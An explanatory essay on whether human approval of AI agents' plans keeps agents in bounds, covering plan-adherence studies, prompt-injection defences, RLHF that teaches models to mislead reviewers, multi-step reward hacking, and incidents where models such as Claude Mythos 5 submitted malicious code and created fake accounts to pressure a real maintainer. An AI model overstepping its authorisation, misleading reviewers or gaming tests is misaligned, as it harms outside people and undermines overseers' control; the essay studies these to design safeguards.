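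The plan's influence also tends to fade as the agent works. At the start, a 400-word plan may be most of what the model has read about the task. Fifty tool calls later, the conversation may contain 80,000 words of files, logs and error messages, and the plan is only 0.5% of it. Language models often make poorer use of material from earlier in a long context. The model may also follow a routine it learned from training on thousands of similar tasks instead of the plan.

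### How to measure plan adherence

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs on real bug reports by SWE-agent, a coding agent that works with different models. In the four phases of the standard plan, the agent finds the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), changes the code (patch) and tests the change (validation). The researchers' software labelled each action with a phase, and two of the researchers checked 320 labels by hand, with almost perfect agreement.

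They then scored each run from 0 to 1 on three measures:

- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases that the agent first reached in the planned order, divided by the number planned.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were either in the plan or in the run. It falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

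The overall score is the cube root of the three measures multiplied together.

In one run, the agent went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it without writing any tests. The patch didn't fix the bug. The agent carried out two of the four phases, so phase compliance was 2/4, or 0.5. Those two came in the right order, so order compliance was also 2/4. The agent added no other phases, so phase fidelity was 4/4, or 1. The overall score was (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

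A score of 0.63 may seem high for an agent that skipped all the testing. The measure penalises additions even less. An agent that completed all four phases in order and then did one unplanned kind of work would have a fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of 0.93. It would get the same score whether the extra work was writing a summary or deleting a database, and whether it did this once or a hundred times. That is reasonable for studying how agents fix bugs, but an organisation that wants to know whether an agent stayed within what was approved should count unapproved side effects separately.

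### Good plans, poor plans and reminders

The study tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, each under eight settings. These included the standard plan, no plan, and versions of the standard plan with a phase missing, added or moved.

All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the same routine even without the plan. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, although it followed the plan least closely. A plan can apparently help a model focus even when the model skips some of the steps.

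Agents generally did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it submitted patches that it would otherwise have tested and corrected. Some of the harm came from formatting errors. When the plan omitted reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, and the repeated errors eventually ended those runs. Other models may not have that weakness.

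The models didn't always follow the altered plans. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests in some runs after the researchers had removed that phase. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first. That was probably good engineering, but a reviewer who strikes a step from a plan can't assume the agent will skip it, so the harness has to block the step if it is dangerous.

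In another setting, the software repeated the standard plan every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs. Compliance with the plan rose for DeepSeek-V3 but barely changed for the others, so the reminders may have helped mostly by bringing agents back from distractions, such as exploring irrelevant folders.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. With no plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, though only 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have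 seen the solution in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance is useful as a warning sign during a run but should not be maximised.

### Do agents complete every step in order?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test. A model wrote its own plan for a task, and an ordinary agent loop then received the plan as part of its instructions. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed, so an agent that planned to fetch and clean a mug could search two countertops for it without breaking the plan.

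The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Depending on the model and the tasks, the agents kept to between 12% and 68% of their plans. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
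|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Some of the figures for the longest plans come from very few runs, but the decline is clear. Part of it is arithmetic, because missing one step means the agent hasn't followed the plan. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step as planned, it will keep to 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web results look much like this. The decline was steeper on the household chores, perhaps partly because each run was limited to 24 actions and a long plan could use them up. Agents like these will probably depart from a ten-step plan in at least one step.

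The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan written in prose. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71 of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. People can easily disagree about whether an agent has carried out a step such as "look around and identify the location of a pillow". Approved plans need steps that are easier to check, such as "delete the 312 accounts on this list".

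### What happens when software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that controlled the order of work itself. It supported four kinds of plan:

- In a predefined plan, the agent follows a fixed list of steps and can't revise it.
- In a sequential plan, it can revise the remaining steps after each result.
- In a hierarchical plan, it divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
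- In a search plan, it writes up to four competing plans, tries each from a fresh start and keeps the most promising result.

The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the tasks.

| Tasks | Plan given as advice | Predefined plan, enforced | Kind of plan chosen by the model, enforced | Best kind of plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 72% | 92% |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
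| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 42% | 44% |
| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 46% | 58% |

The rise from 48% to 92% on the household chores depended on picking the best of four kinds of plan after trying them all on the same tasks. When the model had to choose the kind of plan in advance, it reached 72%. The 92% also came from search plans, which get several attempts. Extra attempts alone don't explain the result, since an agent without a plan reached only 53% with three attempts and the same method of choosing between them. Even so, an agent can't try several ways of deleting accounts from a live database and keep the best outcome, so it would need a copy to practise on.

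The column for predefined plans is the most relevant to approved plans, because a person who approves a list of steps usually expects the agent to follow it. Enforcement makes an agent more predictable but doesn't reliably make it more successful. With predefined plans, this model's gains were small, and its success rate on WebArena fell by ten percentage points. Gemma-4-26B, a weaker agent on the chores, gained far more on them, rising from 15% to 52%.

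An agent can also stop partway through an enforced plan. With predefined plans, the agents completed every step in 54–73% of household runs but only about 1% of software runs, where they usually reached their limit first. If the database clean-up stops between the deletion and the billing tests, the accounts are gone and nobody knows whether billing still works. Before approving a plan, a reviewer should consider what state the system would be in if the agent stopped after each step.

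### How far the results apply

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and Oota and colleagues used small or fast ones. A stronger model may follow its plan more reliably, or it may deviate more often because it finds better options.

No person had approved any of the plans. One study used a general routine supplied with the software, and in the other the model wrote the plan itself. An agent might behave differently if it were told that a user had approved the plan and that it must ask before changing anything. The researchers also counted departures from the plan without measuring whether they did any damage. The results are good evidence that putting a plan in the conversation doesn't bind an agent to it, but they don't show how often an organisation's approved plans will go wrong.

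### Keeping an agent within its approval

The easiest remedy is to remind the agent of the approved plan. The harness can store the plan in a file and copy it back into the conversation every few steps and whenever it shortens the conversation. This would address the problem Summer Yue described, in which an agent lost its instruction to wait and began deleting email, but reminders can't force an agent to follow the plan.

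Enforced execution is stronger. The harness runs the steps itself and calls the model only where a step needs judgement. In the clean-up, it could block the deletion until the backup had succeeded. This works well when every step is known beforehand, as with Terraform's saved plan files, but the harness will also carry out any mistakes in the plan.

Many tasks don't allow that much certainty. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to chart last week's sales. It plans to request the figures from one address, but the billing service has moved them to another. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each test result determines what to look at next. A plan can include alternatives for some failures, but nobody can list every possible failure.

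Xiang and colleagues therefore separate the plan, which describes how the agent might complete the task, from the policy, which defines what the agent is allowed to do. The agent can change its plan as long as it stays within the policy. For the clean-up, the policy might let the agent read any table, write new backup files, and delete only the approved accounts and their 4,870 orders. The harness checks each proposed action against the policy and requires new approval for any action outside it.

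| What the agent proposes after the backup fails | Within the approval? | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Save the backup to another approved disk | Yes | Allow it and record the change |
| Delete last month's backups to make room | No, this is a new deletion | Ask the reviewer |
| Skip the backup and delete the accounts | No, although the deletion itself has approval | Refuse until the backup exists, or ask |
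| Delete 321 accounts instead of 312 | No, nine are not on the list | Refuse, or ask about the nine |

A list of permitted actions would not catch an agent that skips the backup before a deletion, because the deletion is on the list. The policy also has to require that the backup happen first.

The comparison has to cover the details of an action as well as its type. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes a defence based on such comparisons, distinguishes two goals an attacker may have. One is to make the agent use a tool the request didn't call for, such as sending an email when the user asked for a summary of one. The other is to make it use the right tool on the wrong target, such as deleting a system folder when the user asked it to delete a temporary one. A check of tool names would catch only the unrequested email.

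Ordinary code can compare folder names and count accounts, but it can't easily tell whether a new web address serves the same purpose as the old one, so a model or a person has to decide. If a model decides, Xiang and colleagues recommend showing it a structured description of the proposed change rather than the original web page or error message, because an attacker may have written that text.

A model can also review the whole record afterwards. The judge in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts every omitted step as a failure to follow the plan, even if the final result is good, and separately checks whether the agent followed any revised plan. Liu and colleagues warn that such scoring is costly and may be inconsistent. It can help an organisation decide whether to trust an agent with the next task, but it can't prevent a deletion that the agent has already made.

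Asking for approval again adds to approval fatigue, so the request should show only what has changed since the reviewer last approved the plan. If an agent has to ask again on most tasks, the original approvals are probably too narrow.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted

Letting an agent revise its plan creates a security risk, because the message that leads it to try a new address could be a prompt injection. Several designs remove this risk by completing the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider might have written.

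Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate this with an assistant that can access a user's email and calendar and is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John. The software fixes both calls and the recipient before the assistant reads the calendar. If a calendar invitation contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, those instructions can't add a third call, but they can still change the text of the email, so John might receive a false schedule.

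CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, turns the plan into a short computer program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to remind Bob of a meeting the next day and tells the agent to look for Bob's address in the latest email. One model sees only this request and writes a program with three steps:

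1. Fetch the user's last email.
2. Have a second model, which has no tools, extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, but it might make the second model return the attacker's address. The agent would then follow its plan exactly but send the reminder to the wrong person. CaMeL guards against this by tracking where each value came from. If the address came from an email and the user's rules don't already allow it, the software that runs the program can ask the user before sending anything. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, and Willison warns that frequent questions would bring back approval fatigue.

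Rules can also check the wrong value. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop, and the agent looks up the price online. A rule that checks only the recipient would allow the payment even if a malicious page had inflated the price. A reviewer who approved the plan at the start would have seen a step to pay Joe the price of the bouquet, but not the amount.

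Fixed plans are especially awkward for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Since the planning model never sees the screen, it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for simpler tasks with well-defined tools. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker could also steer them into the wrong branch. In one example, the planning model had written a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like one.

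These programs are also too long for most people to review before approving them. The design keeps out injected steps, but someone who reads at most a page of a plan is unlikely to check 40 branches.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the long program with a small one for each action. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The agent commits to typing the review into the description field before reading it, so a sentence in the review such as "paste this into the title" can't change where the text goes. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a related system in which the planning model never sees the untrusted parts of the screen. It receives answers drawn from them as hidden values, which it can use for minor actions such as scrolling or replying to the user.

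On 400 website tasks, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for one that had to plan the whole task in advance. These tests contained no attacks, so they show how little the protection reduces performance. How well it protects depends on the design and on the software correctly separating trusted from untrusted parts of the page. Secure-CUA also limits human oversight, because the agent writes each program as it goes and never has a complete plan for someone to approve at the start.

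Test results can make whole-task plans look more practical than they are. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test of defences against prompt injection, require an agent to change its plan or policy along the way.

For a payment, a harness could fix the steps in advance and still ask a person to approve the final values just before it sends the money. The user who wanted to pay Joe back would then see "Pay Joe $400" and could refuse it without knowing anything about prompt injection.

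## Why can a plan look sane and still be wrong?

A plan can cause harm even when the preview is accurate, an attentive reviewer reads all of it, and the agent does exactly what it describes. The plan may leave out an important fact, or its steps may be harmless individually but harmful together. The reviewer may not know enough to judge it. Or the developer may have trained the model on people's approval, which taught it what gets approved.

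### The case for AI that only shows its plans

People argued over whether showing plans is enough long before language models could act as agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of future AI. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design called "tool AI".

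The model for it was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions:

- A tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, given the data it has. It then explains the calculation to the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives.
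- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

A tool differs from an agent only in the last step, so a programmer could have the software explain its chosen action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery, because nothing in its instructions rewards it for persuading the user. If the tool needed more data, it could propose how to collect it, and people could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once those had proved reliable. This is close to starting an agent in plan-only mode and then giving it autonomy in stages.

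Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that "explain the consequences to the user" is easy to write in English but very hard to write as a program. The program has to choose among possible explanations, so someone has to define what makes one good. If a good explanation is one that leads to good results, the program may tell the user something false that happens to produce them. Rewarding accurate predictions can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

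Karnofsky's argument depends on whether the explanation simply displays the calculation or the system selects it for its effect on the reader. He was right about Google Maps, which draws the route from the same data it used to rank it, much as Terraform computes its list of changes. A language model generates its prose plan as text, and training has shaped that text partly by how people reacted to similar text. An enforced plan-only mode separates planning from execution, as Karnofsky wanted, but it doesn't provide the transparent explanation his argument also relied on.

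Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

### A fact that isn't in the plan

Suppose an agent deletes 312 test accounts and their 4,870 orders exactly as approved, but a week earlier the tax authority had written to the company asking it to keep all its sales records, including test ones. The company has now destroyed records it had to keep. A rehearsal on a perfect copy of the database would not have revealed the problem, because the letter was in a lawyer's inbox.

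A missing fact of this kind caused the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A plan to break into the exercise's target would have looked fine to any reviewer who believed the instructions. The error was also hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed the fourth, which was discovered only when staff were assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator.

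The best safeguard is to have the plan list the facts it depends on, and to check them independently of the agent. Before a simulated attack, the harness could try to open a public website and call off the exercise if the page loads. Before a permanent deletion, the company could send the plan to whoever handles its legal obligations. This helps only with facts that someone thinks to list, but "we are not connected to the internet" and "nobody needs these records" are fairly obvious ones to include.

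### A good picture of a bad outcome

Sometimes the model's calculations include the fact that the reviewer is missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The plans for operating the machinery are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge each plan by a prediction model's picture of what the security camera would show if the system carried it out. The system searches for plans whose pictures look good.

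The predicted camera image looks equally good whether the plan stops a thief, swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera. The prediction is accurate in all three cases, because the camera would show a diamond.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install several independent ones. But these cameras would be there to protect the diamond from the security system itself, and a more capable system might find plans that fool them too.

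They would rather ask the prediction model whether the diamond is still there. To forecast that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the model must in some form have worked out that the tampering will happen. One approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions, and to train it on simple cases in which people know the answers. Two very different reporters could pass that training:

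- A direct translator converts what the prediction model has worked out into terms people use.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple cases, so training can't distinguish them. When a plan leaves the camera showing a diamond that is gone, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

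ARC then ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening.

Ordinary agents face a milder version of the problem. Suppose an agent plans to clear the alerts on a company's monitoring dashboard and forecasts a dashboard with no alerts. The forecast would be the same whether the agent repaired the faults or switched off the alerts. Here the reviewer can still read the commands, so a preview should include them along with the predicted result. It also helps to measure success with something the plan can't alter, such as the bank's record of payments received.

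### Harmless steps with a harmful sum

Suppose an agent proposes to give an outside accountant access to a company's Finance folder. A manager approves, knowing that the folder contains only invoices. The next day, the agent proposes to tidy a shared drive by moving the payroll spreadsheet into the Finance folder, and a different manager approves. The accountant can now read everyone's salary, even though both previews were accurate and neither manager was careless.

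An attentive person would have a fair chance of noticing the problem if both steps were in one plan. But agents often work across many sessions and ask different people for approval, and each person sees only part of the sequence.

The best solution is to preview both the step and the state it will leave behind. Before moving the spreadsheet, the harness could list everyone who would gain access to it, including the accountant. Hossain and colleagues used the same idea when they showed reviewers that an ordinary-looking attachment contained raw invoice rows.

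Someone still has to choose which combined effects to compute. File access is easy to compute because the system already stores who can open what. It is much harder to write a program to detect when six polite payment reminders, each approved separately, have become harassment of a customer whose payment is in dispute.

### Plans the reviewer can't judge

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the move to show that even an expert overseer can't always predict whether an action will turn out well. An expert who had to approve AlphaGo's moves might well have refused that one.

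A reviewer who has learned that the system's strange ideas often work may make the opposite, more dangerous mistake of approving one that doesn't. In Go, the final score reveals the error, but most work has a much vaguer measure of success, so a bad strategy can keep looking good for a long time.

Explaining a plan doesn't necessarily help a reviewer check it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through billions of possible sequences. Similarly, if an AI system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein it predicted would cure cancer, a reviewer could read every letter and still be unable to confirm that the protein would fold into the predicted shape.

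For plans like these, a small trial is usually better than a longer explanation. A laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells, even if nobody understood why it worked. A company could try an unfamiliar pricing scheme on 1% of its customers. But a trial shows only the effects that appear while it runs, so a scheme that raises revenue this month and drives customers away next year would pass.

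If no trial is possible, the remaining option is to limit the agent to steps that the reviewer can judge. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately. The agent will then miss some plans better than anything its reviewers would have thought of. For a permanent action such as deleting records, I expect most organisations to accept this limitation, because an unusually clever method is seldom worth much.

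### What training on approval rewards

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's outputs, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. Training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This rewards outputs that look good to people. These outputs usually are good, but training has no separate reward for actually being good.

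Reviewing plans before they run can favour convincing mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed plans, 80 with obvious flaws and 20 with flaws that are hard to see. If reviewers approve 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, they approve 8 plans with obvious flaws and 16 with hidden ones. Hidden flaws were in 20% of the flawed plans the model wrote, but they are in two-thirds of the 24 that reviewers approved.

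If training teaches the model to write more plans like the approved ones, two-thirds of its next flawed plans will have hidden flaws. Reviewers who are as careful as before will then approve about 57% of the flawed plans instead of 24%. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Training may well make it write sound plans more often too, since reviewers approve those most, but the remaining flawed plans will be harder to catch.

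In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small models on two tasks and hired 45 people to judge the results. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the judges had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and the judges had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

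| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs, and the judges didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

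Training made the models' mistakes harder to catch with the checks people used. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards the evidence was more persuasive and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. One judge cited made-up economic statistics as the reason for believing a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the judges relied on a few simple tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. The researchers had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest.

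A control run rewarded correctness itself. The model then gave more correct outputs, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small even for 2024 and the judges were short of time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's size.

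One remedy is to reward results instead of approval, which works well for tasks with a reliable test of correctness. But a model can also learn to exploit a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported cheating in all its evaluations of cybersecurity skills, according to its list of publications. Another remedy is to show judges a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the model's advice. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liang and colleagues that uses this to reduce flattery, but argue that rewards based on consequences bring a different danger.

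### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The danger is that a model learns to use an early step to make a later one easier to pass. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their proposal, MONA, changes which rewards count towards each action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

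where rᵢ is the immediate reward, the later terms are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single one:

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must base this forecast on whether the action seems sensible and not on what happened afterwards. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer understands and expects to work.

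In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. It earned reward for each correct test, and later for passing the tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that a trivial program could pass. A reviewer checking the tests one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

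Under MONA, writing the tests earned no credit for the program's later success. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the tests it hadn't seen. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers told the starting model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

A simpler experiment used a game in which an agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to cover the camera with a block, then push both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped. In a further experiment, the researchers based the overseer's approval on simulated results instead of foresight, and multi-step hacking returned.

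MONA is a good defense against plans whose harmless steps set up a harmful one, but a much weaker defense against persuasive mistakes. The agent still gains if the overseer wrongly believes that an action will turn out well, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the misleading answers in Wen's experiment took only one step, so MONA wouldn't have removed the incentive to produce them. It also wouldn't remove the incentive to produce a misleading long plan if a reviewer approves the plan all at once. MONA would also make a discovery like AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible. In 2025, MONA's inventors thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

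An organisation that buys its agent can't change how the developer trained it, but it can avoid adding to the pressure to produce plans that win approval. A team that keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until reviewers approve more plans is selecting for approval, just as training does. It would do better to have an expert who didn't approve the plans check how a sample of them turned out.

### Does an agent behave the same way in rehearsal?

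Watching an agent in rehearsal for a few months can settle these doubts only if the agent behaves the same way when its actions have real effects. An accident in July 2026 gave UK AISI a reason to investigate this.

UK AISI was testing whether agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Willison quotes the technical report, which lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting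 harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out how much that belief mattered. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

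With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. How much the models' answers and actions differed depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models.

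Plan-only modes can miss errors because a plan is closer to an answer than to an action. A model may correctly explain why a step would be wrong, then take that step an hour later in the middle of a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check this.

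Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude Code, although human programmers who use Claude Code have such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to finish tasks contributes to it, though their evidence for the cause is indirect. A reviewer would have seen a reason for each step, and would have had to notice that all the reasons favoured continuing.

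The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
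| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A rehearsal can exaggerate the danger if the model recognises a simulation and does things it wouldn't do to real people, which makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret. It can also hide the danger if the model recognises a test of its conduct and behaves better than usual. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was being tested, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*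 (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

A score of zero can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. In 2025, after finding no sabotage in tests of three Claude models, UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A model's visible reasoning won't always show why it held back, because such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do.

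Bad behaviour in rehearsal should therefore count for more than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even if the model has said that nothing is real, partly because some models also say this during real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, particularly in a plan-only mode, where the harness adds an instruction that the agent can't change anything yet. To learn how the agent acts when it can make changes, a team has to watch it do real work, starting with tasks where mistakes would do little damage.

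## When is undoing or automatic checking better than asking a person?

When mistakes would do little damage, having a person approve a plan is sometimes not worth the time it takes. The alternatives are to let the agent act and then undo whatever goes wrong, or to have an automatic reviewer check each action. Both let the agent keep working while people do other things, but some actions still need a person's approval.

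### What planning first costs

The biggest drawback of asking a person is often the wait. If a developer starts an agent at 10 p.m. and it asks for approval of its plan at 10:05, it does nothing until morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. without approvals and had three proposed code changes ready the next day. Nuro uses these overnight runs for tasks with a measurable goal, such as reducing a program's memory use, so the agent can check its own progress. According to Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

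A plan can also be out of date soon after someone approves it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Its first plan fixed only 2 of 13 problems, and it tried again at least five times on more than 30% of the problems. If a person had to approve each new plan, the service would stay down while the agent waited.

Some tasks are too small to plan. A plan to fix a typo takes longer to read than the corrected line, and the developer can reverse a bad correction in seconds.

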